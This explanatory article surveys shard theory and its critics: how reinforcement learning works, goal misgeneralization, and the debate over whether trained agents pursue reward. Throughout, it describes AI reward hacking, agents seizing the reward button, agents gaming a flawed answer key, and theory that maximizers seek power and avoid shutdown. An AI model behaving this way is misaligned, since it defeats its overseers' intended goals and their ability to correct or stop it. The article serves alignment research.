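# Shard theory since 2022: its predictions, its experiments and its critics

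## Reinforcement learning and the origins of shard theory

Shard theory is a research program in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, who earned his doctorate in computer science there, began it in 2022. It tries to explain how a system that learns from rewards comes to value some things and not others. Pope and Turner hold that such a system acquires many drives, each active only in some situations, and that it does not come to pursue reward itself. They meant this to apply to humans as well as artificial neural networks. Much of the dispute over the theory depends on details of how machines learn, so this account begins with reinforcement learning.

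### Policies, rewards and training

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in some environment, a training process scores what it does, and the scores change how it acts later. One example is the video game CoinRun, on which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). A character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. At every step, a neural network called the *policy* takes in the pixels on the screen and outputs a probability for each available action, such as jumping or moving right. The *reward* is the number that the training process assigns to what happened, here 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for anything else. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish, and reaching the coin ends it.

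The network's computation involves two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The *weights* determine how the network turns any input into an output. Training changes them, and they stay fixed while the trained network runs. The *activations* are the intermediate results the network computes while processing a particular screen, and it computes new ones for each screen. Several of the experiments that came out of shard theory altered a trained network's activations without changing its weights.

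CoinRun agents learn by a *policy-gradient* method, a family that includes the older REINFORCE and the now common PPO. The weights start out random, so the character at first jumps about aimlessly. The training process runs many episodes, sampling each action from the policy's probabilities, and records the actions and rewards. If an action was followed by more reward than usual from that point in the game, the process shifts the weights slightly to make that action more probable on similar screens, and if less reward followed, it shifts them the other way. After many rounds, the character runs straight to the coin it once reached only by luck.

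Two features of this procedure recur in the arguments about shard theory. First, it assigns credit coarsely. When the agent reaches the coin, a pointless hop along the way becomes more probable, as does the jump that cleared the last obstacle, until later rounds reverse the hop's gain. Second, the reward is never an input to the CoinRun network and affects the agent only by changing the network's weights.

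Large language models are trained in stages. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses this process as its model of how developers might build far more capable systems. Developers first *pretrain* the network to predict text, which requires no reward. They then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers, a second network learns to predict those judgments, and its predictions serve as the reward. In this stage, the language model is the policy, and its actions are the pieces of text it produces.

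### Goal misgeneralization

Suppose a newcomer to a town follows a colleague to the office every morning, and the manager thanks him for arriving, which is exactly what the manager wants him to do. After a month, the newcomer could have learned either to go to the office or to follow the colleague, since both lessons fit his experience equally well. If the colleague goes to the dentist one morning and the newcomer follows, he is competently pursuing the wrong goal.

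Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*: in new situations, an agent competently pursues a goal other than the one its training was meant to teach. The example comes from an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). An agent in a simulated world earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in an order it did not know in advance. During training, an expert bot visited them in the correct order, so the agent earned reward by following it. The researchers then swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and accumulated negative reward, even though, unlike the agent in CoinRun, it could observe its past reward. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. That is a failure of capability, and it loses less reward, since an agent that does nothing or acts at random in this world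 usually scores 0 or 1.

Langosco and colleagues provided the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In their training levels, the coin always lay at the far right, against a wall. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This is encouraging, but the remedy depends on knowing which two things training has failed to separate.

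Their formal definition compares two explanations of the path τ that a policy takes in the new environment. In the first, the policy is an agent that optimizes some reward function, and averaging over many candidate functions gives the path a probability p_agt(τ). In the second, the policy is a device that follows a fixed rule with no objective, and averaging over many such rules gives p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization occurs when the policy earns little reward in the new environment and, on average over its paths, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). Shah and colleagues extend the concept beyond reinforcement learning and add the condition that the model must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little further tuning would get the model to perform it.

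Both definitions concern behaviour. Shah and colleagues say that theirs does not require an agent to represent a goal internally or to want to pursue one. An agent that goes wrong in this way could have a single mistaken goal, several competing drives or a bundle of habits. Shard theory is a proposal about which of these to expect.

One of their smaller experiments suggests why the answer may be untidy. An agent was rewarded for collecting apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Its training episodes lasted only 25 steps, with monsters almost always present. In longer episodes, it kept gathering shields after it had destroyed the monsters and the shields were no longer needed. It did so less than an agent with a fixed preference for shields would have, but more than an agent that collected them only for protection. Several drives would produce this result, but so would a single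 goal that gives shields some fixed weight.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that a policy can learn the wrong goal because of proxies, which correlate with reward in training and are often easier to learn or more common. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

### Outer and inner alignment

Alignment researchers commonly divide the alignment problem in two. *Outer alignment* means specifying the right objective, and *inner alignment* means getting the agent to pursue the specified objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, popularized the terms.

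Ngo and colleagues describe a standard case of outer failure. Researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grasp a ball, but it learned to hover between the ball and the camera, and the human judges rewarded it because it looked as if it had a grip. Exploiting such a flaw in the reward is called *reward hacking*. The case of the newcomer at the dentist's is an inner failure, because the manager's thanks were correct throughout.

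Real cases can be hard to classify. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, gave competent answers to questions about how to commit crimes. Shah and colleagues class this as goal misgeneralization because they think the model had learned to be informative even when that does harm. Ngo and colleagues call the example speculative, and flawed feedback could produce the same answers.

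Turner came to reject the division altogether. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022) collects the twelve founding essays. In the last, posted on 2 December 2022, he argues that the division turns one hard problem into two extremely hard ones. Designers must write down a reward that expresses exactly what they want, then make the agent adopt it. Human beings do not seem to work like that. No circuit in the brain specifies a person's own children, yet most parents come to love theirs. If reward can produce good values without describing them, designers should not be looking for a perfect description.

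### The agent with one utility function

Pope and Turner thought the two-part division rested on an older picture of what a capable agent is. A *utility function* assigns a number to every possible outcome, and an agent that maximizes it always takes the action with the highest expected number. Many early writers on AI risk assumed that a sufficiently capable system would behave this way and asked which function it would have. For a system trained by reinforcement, the obvious candidate was its reward. Udell's overview *Shard Theory* (2022), written with comments from Pope and Turner, names two rivals to the new theory. One is that the trained agent always aims at reinforcement, and the other is that it comes to pursue a single proxy for reinforcement.

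The picture matters because a maximizer of almost any goal has reason to seek power. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with resources and harder to reach after a shutdown. Turner helped make this argument exact in a paper that NeurIPS accepted in 2021. He proved that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. In a retrospective on his website, TurnTrout, he says that his papers on the subject treated reward as the agent's goal without arguing for that assumption, and that he sometimes fantasizes about retracting the best-known one. He doubts whether the optimal policies described by his theorems tell us much about the policies that training produces, though he does not dispute the theorems themselves.

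This picture is almost literally true of some machines. Ngo and colleagues describe PlaNet, an agent that learns one model to predict the results of its actions and another to predict reward, then searches for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted total reward. They considered it an important open question whether a network without these separate parts does something similar internally.

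### Why human development

Turner dates the work on shard theory from February to December 2022. He writes on TurnTrout that early that year he and Pope noticed "glaring problems" in the classical arguments and tried to rethink the subject. They took people as their main example because, according to Udell, humans are the only generally intelligent agents trained by reinforcement that are available to study.

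Alignment writers had long cited humans as an example, but mostly as Langosco and colleagues do, with evolution as the trainer and humans as a product that missed its target. Pope attacked that analogy in one of the first essays. He preferred to compare AI training to learning within a single lifetime, with the brain's reward circuits in place of the training process. Human values look like a failure of inner alignment if evolution is the trainer, but under Pope's comparison they show that crude rewards can lead a person to care about friends and strangers.

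Pope gave two reasons for the approach in an interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP (2023). The modest one is that anyone who wants to align AI with human values should know what those values are and how they arise. The ambitious one is that the best way to align an AI is to have it form values by the same process as people do. He worried about the parts of human values that nobody would think to specify, and illustrated this with two ways of copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly, but a painter who makes a second picture will also reproduce, at least roughly, the texture of the brushwork and other things nobody thought to measure.

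Filan objected that a camera gives much finer control over whatever one can measure, and asked why researchers should not instead design a method for aligning an AI with any goal they choose. Pope granted that the analogy fails there, but doubted that such a method exists. He said that deep learning was the only approach that had got machines to do much, and that it already resembled the brain in that both learn mostly by predicting what comes next, with a smaller amount of reinforcement.

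The argument relies heavily on that resemblance, which is only a rough one. The painter's advantage depends on repeating the steps that mattered in the original. If human kindness depends on particular innate circuits, or on growing up among people of roughly equal power, then prediction plus reinforcement could repeat the general method and still leave out what made it work.

### The 2022 essays and Team Shard

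The essays appeared on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. Turner's argument that the genome cannot directly specify human values came out on 7 July 2022. The page for the sequence, which Pope and Turner wrote with Charles Foster and Logan Smith, is dated 14 July. *Reward is not the optimization target*, the most widely discussed of the posts, followed that summer. The central statement of the theory, *The shard theory of human values*, was published on 3 September. By then Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. CHAI summarized the essay for its readers under the same title.

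Meanwhile, a research group had formed within MATS, a training program that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors. The summer 2022 cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2022*). According to Udell's *Team Shard Status Report* of 9 August 2022, the core of "Team Shard" was Udell, Michael Einhorn and Pope, and the team nominally belonged to the stream of another researcher, John Wentworth. The group had an agent playing CoinRun and planned to see what it valued in unfamiliar levels. In the comments under the post, the team admitted that its early planning had taken too little account of Langosco and colleagues' existing results, and said it was moving to text adventures played by language models.

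Turner had his own team in the next round of SERI MATS. SERI MATS (2022) listed him and Pope among 17 mentors, with online training from 7 November 2022 and research in Berkeley from 3 January to 24 February 2023. Turner had tired of arguing on the internet and wanted experimental results. A year-long stipend of $220,000 supported his move to experiments, and ARM Fund's *Alexander Turner* dates it to 1 January 2023.

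Both mentors' groups worked with neural networks without trying to give them anything like a human childhood. Pope's group worked on automatic ways to detect how further training changes a language model's behaviour. When Filan asked on AXRP why the projects looked so unlike the theory, Pope answered that current training was already close enough to human learning. Turner's group worked on a maze-solving network from the study by Langosco and colleagues. According to the post list on TurnTrout, the group published a set of predictions about the network on 1 March 2023 and its first findings ten days later.

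## What shard theory claims and what would count against it

Results from a maze-solving network can support shard theory or count against it only if the theory makes some outcomes less likely than others. Pope and Turner explained the theory mostly through examples of how a drive forms. The best known, about a baby and a pouch of juice, comes from their September 2022 essay, *The shard theory of human values*. The essay is fairly definite about how drives begin but vague about how they later combine, so the theory's claims about how drives begin are much easier to test.

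### How a drive for juice forms

The example makes three assumptions about the brain. The first is that most of the circuits that will later make decisions start out close to random. The second is that the brain learns by the same mixture of prediction and reinforcement that Pope saw in deep learning. The third is that its reward circuits are inborn and detect only simple things, such as sugar on the tongue. Pope told Filan on AXRP that the genome also sets the heartbeat, some reactions to pain and a tendency to look at faces, so he does not regard newborns as blank slates.

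Suppose a baby waving her arms happens to grab a juice pouch and tastes sugar. Her reward circuits fire, and the brain strengthens some of its recent activity. Choosing which activity to strengthen is called *credit assignment*. Udell sketches a crude rule that such simple circuits could follow, in which they strengthen every computation that ran in the last 30 seconds and was not already running just before. This rule reinforces the reaching movement, but also any twitches that accompanied it. Like the pointless hop in CoinRun, the twitches later fade or at most survive as tics.

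The sight of a pouch triggered the reaching, so the reaching becomes more likely when a pouch is next in view, but not in unrelated situations such as bath time. Other computations can become linked to the reaching. If crying once brought an adult with the pouch, crying is strengthened too, because it led to the sight that triggers the reaching. Pope and Turner use *shard* to mean the whole collection of computations that similar past rewards strengthened and that now influence decisions in certain contexts. At this stage, a shard can be as simple as a reflex.

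Meanwhile, the baby builds a *world model* by predicting what she will sense. This internal picture of her surroundings includes things out of sight. One day, knowing there is juice behind her, she happens to turn round, sees it and drinks. The reward strengthens her tendency to turn round whenever her world model places juice behind her. The drive now responds to juice as she understands it, so it no longer needs a patch of colour in front of her eyes. This is the sense in which Pope and Turner say that the shard cares about juice, and not about the taste or the reward. Udell adds that no shard can respond to a concept that the network does not represent anywhere.

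An older child can imagine several courses of action and choose among them. Pope and Turner describe the influence of shards on this choice as *bidding*. The juice shard affects planning in whatever ways have made juice-getting plans more likely in the past. If a memory of juice once came to mind at the right moment and led the child to the fridge, the reward strengthened that kind of recall. If that never happened, the shard has no particular tendency to prompt the memory, even if doing so would get the child juice.

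Animals and people can also learn to find new things rewarding. On AXRP, Pope gave the example of a dog that hears a sound before every treat and eventually finds the sound rewarding. He thinks people likewise learn to reward some of their own thoughts, so a person can acquire a shard that steers her away from rude ones. This extends the theory to values unrelated to rewards such as sugar. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because an investigator who finds no external reward behind a value can always suppose an internal one.

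### Rival pictures of an agent

To show how an agent made of shards differs from a single utility maximizer, Pope described someone who hides Oreos from herself. An agent with fixed values for biscuits and fitness would weigh the two and either eat or not, so it would gain nothing by hiding the packet. Hiding it makes sense if her wish for a biscuit is active mainly when she can see one and her wish for fitness is active in calmer moments. Udell similarly explained that most people avoid heroin because they foresee that it would strengthen a drive their other drives oppose, whereas an agent that simply wanted reinforcement would take it.

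Both examples are evidence against modelling an agent as a maximizer whose preferences never change. They count less strongly against utility theory in general, since economists have long modelled people who restrict their future choices because they expect their preferences to change.

A shard-based agent may also become harder to distinguish from a maximizer as it grows more capable. Udell presents shards as what a utility function looks like in an agent too small to store one, and expects perfectly negotiating shards to act almost like a single maximizer. Pope told Filan that he used to believe something similar but came to doubt it. The shards would have to forecast every context the agent might enter and weight themselves accordingly, and he thought the computation would probably grow exponentially. A highly capable agent with one consistent goal would therefore fit Udell's version of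 the theory but be very surprising under Pope's.

Like shard theory, a *subagent model* divides the mind into parts, but its parts have their own goals and pursue them more or less rationally. A shard need not be rational or even goal-directed, and in the basic account it does no planning. The two ideas overlap, though. Kaj Sotala, who had published a subagent model, pointed out that his subagents can lie dormant for long periods, and that some are only habits sending competing bids to a selector. Udell expects large shards to become clever enough to scheme against one another. He imagines a student who turns down the most prestigious law school because it would strengthen an egotistical streak that the rest of her dislikes. Mature shards of this sort are hard to tell from subagents, but shard theory still differs in claiming that past reinforcement produced them all.

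Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works from neuroscience, divides the brain into a large *learning subsystem*, which learns from scratch within a lifetime, and a much smaller *steering subsystem*, which is mostly built in and guides the first. He has said that he more or less accepts Pope and Turner's restriction of the built-in part to rewards, learning rules and a few reflexes. He rejected the reading that he differs from shard theory by also building in social instincts and complex drives such as disgust. In his account of disgust, the genome supplies the grimace and the accompanying feelings, while experience supplies the concept and most of the situations that provoke it. Pope treats Byrnes as an ally and cites Byrnes's fifteen-part series on the brain to support his own assumptions. Any remaining difference concerns how much the built-in circuits do after birth, which experiments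 on artificial networks without such circuits could hardly settle.

### The nine theses

Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher outside Team Shard, set out the theory as nine theses in December 2022. He discussed them with Turner beforehand but warned that he had probably misrepresented the team in places. Some of the theses were much more testable at the time than others.

| Thesis | What would count against it | Could anyone have checked in 2022? | Rival view |
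|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents are well described as made of shards, each active in some contexts | An agent that ranks outcomes by one internal standard in every context | Partly. Researchers could inspect small agents but had no agreed test for a shard | The agent has one utility function and searches for the best action |
| 2. Most shards attach to concepts in the world model | Agents that mostly chase a sensation or the reward signal once it comes apart from the object that used to produce it | Yes for the behaviour of small agents, but hardly for what they represent | Agents value sensations or reward |
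| 3. Shards bid for plans in ways shaped by past reinforcement | A drive that systematically gains influence by tactics that reinforcement never shaped | No | Each subagent plans for itself |
| 4. Reward is a poor description of what a trained agent aims at | Agents that reliably go after reward when reward and task come apart | Yes in simple games, but not in systems that understand their own training | Varied training favours agents that aim at reward |
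| 5. Shards that pursue goals strategically take control from those that only react | Long training that leaves the reflexes as influential as before | No, without a way to follow shards through training | Drives merge and reconcile, with no winner |
| 6. Values depend heavily on the path of training and little on the network's architecture | The same values after differently ordered training, or different values in different architectures given the same training | Yes, in small networks | Architecture shapes values, and broad training removes accidents of path |
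| 7. Designers can reliably shape final values through the reward schedule | Identical schedules that yield different values, or values that shift as the agent grows more capable | Yes for small agents, but not for large gains in capability | The link from training to values is too erratic to rely on |
| 8. Goal misgeneralization is not a separate problem for alignment | Designers who can predict how values form and still cannot prevent harmful goals in new situations | No. The test requires thesis 7 to hold first | Inner and outer alignment each need a solution |
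| 9. Shard theory describes human values well | Specific human values that follow genes and have no plausible history of reward | Partly, from existing studies of heredity | Evolution built many specific values into the genome |

Chan thought that studying small networks could answer many questions about shard theory. He proposed looking for shards in the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained, and directly measuring how much the training path and the architecture affect what a network learns. A small team could have done either project in 2022.

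Several theses are qualified, so a single counterexample would not refute them. An agent can be "well described" as shards to a greater or lesser degree, and the claim that most shards attach to concepts allows a few to attach to sensations. Testing such claims requires a count or a measured effect. For instance, a researcher could compare how accurately two contextual drives and one fixed goal each predict an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar levels. None of the 2022 statements included a threshold at which the shard description would have failed.

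The first and fifth theses are also harder to test together. If strategic shards tend to take over, a long-trained agent might have one dominant drive that is active everywhere. An observer could describe such an agent either as a utility maximizer or as a set of shards in which one had become dominant. To tell which it was, the observer would have to watch the agent during training. The theory requires several drives to be visible then, while an agent that was a maximizer from the start would show only one.

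Pope does not seem to hold all of the sixth thesis. In an addendum to the AXRP transcript, he writes that deep learning "just isn't that delicate / order dependent". He cites an experiment in which researchers trained image classifiers with different architectures on different data and found that they learned the images in much the same order. That supports the thesis's claim that architecture matters little, but weighs against its claim that the training path matters a great deal. Pope welcomes the stability because it would let developers learn from small experiments. If training an agent in a different order left its values unchanged, the result would refute half of the thesis as Chan lists it, but Pope could count it in his favour.

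### What the theory's authors predicted

Near the end of the interview, Filan asked Pope whether the theory made falsifiable predictions about people or machine learning. They had already discussed the prediction that nobody will find a method qualitatively better than deep learning with prediction and reinforcement. Pope had argued that any alternative would either fail or turn out to be equivalent to deep learning, and that a sufficiently intelligent observer might see this equivalence even in a system with no explicit objective and no optimizer. That allowance makes it hard to name a discovery that would refute the prediction. A better method would also do little to undermine shard theory as an account of existing networks.

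Pope also predicted that developers will not get useful systems that optimize for roughly the same thing in every context. He described a language model that had been trained too hard to produce positive sentiment and steered its text towards wedding parties. When it found no way to do so, it produced an end-of-document marker and started a new document about a wedding. Chess programs are useful and already pursue checkmate in every position, so the prediction must concern general-purpose systems. It then rules out an assistant that does many kinds of work well while pursuing one aim throughout. But outward flexibility would not rule out such an aim, because, as Filan remarked, bringing every conversation round to weddings takes flexible thinking.

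Pope called most of the theory's successes retrodictions, meaning that it explains facts people already knew. His examples included the resemblance between human learning and successful deep learning, and the way a language model's apparent values change with its prompt. To show that the theory could not explain every possible observation, he cited the September essay's joke about people being anxious around very tall sunflowers. Nobody has a built-in reward circuit for sunflowers, so the theory gives no reason to expect this fear, and people generally do not have it. The example shows that the theory rules something out, but nobody had proposed that people fear sunflowers. A harder test would be a common fear or attachment for which rival theories predict an innate source and shard theory predicts a history of reward.

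Pope claimed little for shard theory on the question that matters most for safety, whether it rules out evil values. He said it cannot, because some humans are evil and a theory that excluded them would be wrong about people. He did conclude from the theory that prediction plus reinforcement can produce real values, so AI developers are not doomed by their choice of method. The rest of his optimism came from other facts about deep learning.

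Turner gave a more concrete forecast in reply to Jacy Reese Anthis (2022), whose *Unpacking "Shard Theory" as Hunch, Question, Theory, and Insight* asked what kind of theory this was. Turner conceded that the name "may have been a mistake", because the work did not yet make precise predictions. He then described an agent trained on mazes where it starts on the left and the exit, which might be red, is somewhere on the right. He expected the agent to have one component that favours moving right and another that favours approaching red things, rather than simply searching for the exit in every context. It would go right when nothing red was visible and approach red squares when they were, doing both competently. An agent that searched for the exit wherever it was would count against this, as would one that moved incompetently when the two cues no longer coincided. Turner did not say how strong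 each component should be or how the agent would choose when they favoured opposite directions.

Udell was more willing to name a fact that might refute the theory. As people get older, they become better at recognizing which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes years later and without any new punishment. According to shard theory, primitive circuits that lack this understanding carry out credit assignment, so greater wisdom should not improve it. Udell suggested that shards might learn to control which thoughts the brain dwells on, and so strengthen themselves or weaken their rivals, but admitted that this was underexplained. He also thought the whole attempt would probably fail, and he set a demanding standard for success, which was to predict in advance, from the reinforcement alone, which specific values an agent will learn.

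### What was left unspecified

Meeting that standard requires a way to tell whether a network contains a given shard. The 2022 definition refers to computations that are active in certain contexts and come from similar reinforcement events. It does not specify how similar the events must be, or where one computation ends and the next begins. Two researchers could therefore agree about everything a network did and still disagree about whether it had one shard or fifty. Anthis thought that shard theory was still a language under development, in which someone could later state a theory. He compared it to Judea Pearl's causal diagrams, which let researchers state causal claims precisely enough to test but do not assert any particular cause themselves.

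The gap was still open three years later, when Jacob Drori (2025), in *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*, proposed a way to fill it. During reinforcement learning, each update changes the network's weights by some list of numbers, Δθ. Drori suggested collecting many updates and training a *sparse autoencoder* on them, a network that learns to rebuild each item in a dataset from a few recurring parts. Each update would then be roughly a sum

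Δθ ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ,

in which the directions d are the same for all updates and most of the coefficients a are zero for any one update. Updates that use the same direction count as similar, and that direction is a shard.

Drori called these choices somewhat arbitrary and left the experiment to others. The experiment would be hard to run because a list of weight changes is far longer than the lists of activations on which researchers usually train such autoencoders, and storing enough of them takes a lot of memory. A small number of directions also might not be enough, although Drori took some encouragement from a 2025 finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that reinforcement learning changes language models quite sparsely. If the experiment did find a direction that recurs in training, a researcher would still have to show that it influences decisions, and in which contexts.

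The form of a bid was also unsettled. On AXRP, Filan asked Pope whether the same shard can both suggest and judge plans, or whether different shards do each. Pope declined to answer, saying he had no evidence for preferring one framework over another. He later offered a picture without bidding, in which a person or model switches goals according to rules triggered by what it sees or thinks. Udell left open whether shards share one world model or keep partly separate ones, while Chan's second thesis assumes they share one.

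How the bids combine matters most for experiments, because different rules predict different behaviour from the same shards. Suppose a baby can crawl to the juice, to an adult, or to a spot between them. Her juice shard scores these options 3, 0 and 2, and her adult shard scores them 0, 3 and 2. If the brain adds the scores, the totals are 3, 3 and 4. A standard way to turn these totals into probabilities is to raise e to each one and divide by the sum of the results. The baby then goes to the spot in between about 58% of the time, and to the juice or the adult about 21% of the time each. In a toy example, Chan used a different rule, under which the agent follows one shard chosen by lottery. If the two shards have equal chances and each recommends its highest-scoring option, the baby goes to the juice half the time, to the adult half the time, and never to the spot in between. Compromise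 would be evidence for shards under the first rule and against them under the second, and Pope and Turner had not committed to either rule.

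## The argument that trained agents do not pursue reward

The fourth of Chan's nine theses holds that reward is a poor description of what a trained agent aims at. It came with the most detailed argument of the nine, and it does not depend on how shards combine their bids. Turner made this argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* and credited conversations with Pope for the idea. Critics disputed nearly every step, and Turner rewrote one of those steps in November 2022.

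### Two claims under one title

Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. It need not represent reward internally or search for ways to get it. Such an agent would take the reward that eating pizza triggers in the brain over the pizza itself. A high score alone therefore does not make an agent a reward optimizer. The CoinRun agent, for example, never had to choose between the coin and the reward in training.

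The title covers two claims. Turner first says that during training, reward changes the network so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations, and that it is a mistake to read reward as a measure of how good an outcome is. The second claim is a forecast that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward as their main aim. The first claim could be true and the second false, because a process that only adjusts weights might still produce an agent whose main aim is reward.

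Turner also expected capable agents to value reward weakly, as he thinks many people do. In a discussion under Chan's theses, he estimated a roughly 2–5% chance that agents end up making decisions mainly based on reward, or something very close to it, and about a 60% chance that they care about reward at least somewhat for its own sake.

His main example is an agent that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. Suppose the agent later works out what the button does. Turner asks why it would want to press the button itself, when all its training has strengthened ways of dealing with rubbish. His argument has four steps:

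1. Reward strengthens what the agent actually did and the computations that led to it.
2. Early in training, those computations concern the task, so drives towards the task form first.
3. Real agents do not try every action, so training does not force them to discover how much reward they could get by seizing the button.
4. Once an agent is clever enough to see that it could seize the button, its existing drives give it a reason not to, because the new reinforcement would replace them.

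### What one update does

The first step follows from the mathematics of policy gradients. The Stanford course notes *Policy Gradients* give the REINFORCE formula as

∇θ J(θ) = E over τ∼πθ of [ Σₜ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) · R(τ) ].

Here θ is the network's weights, and πθ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy assigns to action aₜ in situation sₜ. τ is an episode, R(τ) is its total reward, and J(θ) is the average total reward that the current policy earns. ∇θ is the direction in which to change the weights to increase a quantity fastest. The formula multiplies the weight change that would make an episode's actions more probable by that episode's total reward.

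Take a policy with two actions, A and B, and one weight for each, both starting at 0. It turns the weights into probabilities by the same exponential rule as in the example of the baby and the juice, so each action has a probability of 50%. The agent samples A and receives a reward of 1. The formula adds 0.5 to A's weight, which is 1 minus A's current probability, and subtracts 0.5 from B's. With a learning rate of 1, the weights become 0.5 and −0.5, and

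π(A) = e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.73.

A reward of 2 would have doubled the step and raised the probability to about 88%. Doubling the learning rate would have had the same effect, which is why Pope and Turner describe reward in these methods as a multiplier on the learning rate.

Suppose there is also a third action, C, in which the agent seizes the reward channel and collects a reward of 1,000, and that C starts with a probability of one in a billion. That reward affects the weights only if the agent samples C, and the chance of this happening even once in a million tries is about 0.1%. Meanwhile, the rewarded sample of A makes C about 11% less likely, because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

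This toy policy exaggerates how isolated an untried action is. A deep network uses the same weights in many situations, so reward for pressing other buttons could make it more likely to press this one. Turner himself relies on this kind of generalization when he suggests that an agent that already runs from wolves can easily learn to run from bears. The example therefore shows that reward from an untried action cannot have reinforced it, but not that the action will stay improbable.

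### Whether thoughts about reward can arise

The second step was stronger in its original form. Turner wrote that agents that do not think about reward before they get it will never become reward optimizers, because training would have no thoughts about reward to reinforce. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, objected that by the same reasoning, a language model that began with only statistical associations between words could never start to use their meanings. Training clearly does build computations that were not there at the start.

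Turner accepted the point and revised the essay on 15 November 2022. In the new version, Turner grants that training could build a drive for reward out of other parts, but calls this only one possible direction. Turner says the most direct route would start from an agent that already acts for the sake of reward.

He also asked why anyone should single out reward. An agent trained to put rubbish away in a blue room could equally well learn to act so that the wall will be blue. But the agent will eventually train in rooms of other colours, where a drive for blue walls earns no reward, while a drive for reward remains useful wherever reward is available.

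Language models weaken this step further, because they already learn the concept of reward from pretraining text about reward, grading and tests. In 2025, Turner added a note to the version on his website, saying he had not understood in 2022 that pretraining would make thoughts about reward available when reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks that training on human feedback may well reinforce those thoughts.

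### Selection for high reward

Turner rejects as invalid the objection that training should produce agents that want reward because it keeps whatever earns high reward. His counterexample is evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but did not produce people who try to leave as many as possible. This shows that selecting for something does not always yield agents that want it, but it is little evidence of how often it does. The example is also in tension with Pope's argument that evolution is a poor guide to AI training. Christiano added that people do have a fairly strong desire for thriving grandchildren, which further selection would strengthen.

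Turner also answers that selection often does not favour pursuing reward over pursuing things that correlate with it. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching the goal and reaching red things just as strongly as pursuing reward. Chan objects that as training broadens, agents that pursue an imperfect proxy will lose out to agents that represent reward and pursue it directly. Redness may correlate with reward in one maze, but hardly anything does across mazes, sonnets and computer programs.

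Turner had partly anticipated this. *Reward is not the optimization target* mentions that in a broad curriculum every task might reinforce thinking about reward, while only one task would reinforce each task-specific drive. He noted that an agent that simply liked all the rewarded activities would do equally well. That is true if the reward is accurate, but Christiano's main objection was that rewards are seldom accurate.

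Suppose the answer key to a test of 100 questions contains three mistakes. An agent that tries to answer correctly scores 97, and one that predicts the key's answers scores 100. Training will start to favour the second strategy once the agent gives a few wrong answers that happen to match the key, which does not require a rare and elaborate action such as seizing a button. Turner's point about untried actions is therefore a weak answer to this case. He replied to Christiano that a higher score is a reason to expect a result but does not describe the steps by which training would reach it. The network might memorize the three wrong answers long before it learned the general strategy of giving whatever answer scores. Memorizing is less likely to be enough if the mistakes follow a pattern and recur in new questions.

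Turner also observed that agents fail to maximize reward even on the tasks they train on. For example, DQN, DeepMind's early Atari agent, died in its games. The selection argument therefore has to allow for poor exploration and limited networks, and he thought that with enough such allowances it no longer predicted reward maximization. But Chan's argument requires only a tendency to maximize reward that grows as training becomes broader and more thorough, which is compatible with DQN's deaths.

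### Exploration and convergence

Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning reaches the policy with the highest reward. One method they cover is *value iteration*, which keeps a table with an estimated value for every situation and repeatedly updates each entry from its neighbours:

V(s) ← max over a of [ r(s, a) + γV(s′) ].

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that action a leads to, and γ discounts future reward. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 100 ten steps ahead is worth about 35 now. Turner's example is a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world. After enough updates, the value estimates at the agent's present location reflect the drug's reward, and the agent sets off to get it.

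Such theorems assume that the agent or its training covers every possibility, so he considers them irrelevant to real agents. An AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself, and people never have to try cocaine.

Chan granted that nobody runs training to convergence in practice. Turner went further and said that the limit of training often makes no sense for realistic agents. He imagined a glitch that would give AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, a million units of reward for an exact sequence of 300 actions. If the agent had a 10% chance of choosing each correct action, it would find the sequence about once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts. The example works because the first 299 actions earn nothing extra. When part of an exploit earns part of the reward, as when slightly more flattering answers get slightly better ratings, training can approach it gradually.

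In the fourth step of Turner's argument, the agent limits its own exploration. He described an agent trained with a reward of 1 for each raspberry it collects, which now faces a maze containing a blueberry with a reward of 100. The agent foresees that eating the blueberry would turn it into a blueberry-seeker that collects fewer raspberries, so it stays out of the maze. A commenter replied that an agent able to foresee this could also foresee the reward. The commenter was confident that EfficientZero, a game-playing system that plans with a learned model of its environment, would go for the blueberry.

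The two predictions concern different agents. An agent that scores possible futures by the reward it expects enters the maze, while one that scores them by values it learned from raspberries may keep away. Turner needs the second kind of agent, and it must understand its own training before it can easily reach the reward channel. In case an agent hits the button by accident early on, he advises designers to keep the button out of its reach until it can predict what pressing it would do. By advising this, he accepts that an agent might otherwise reach the button before it can make that prediction.

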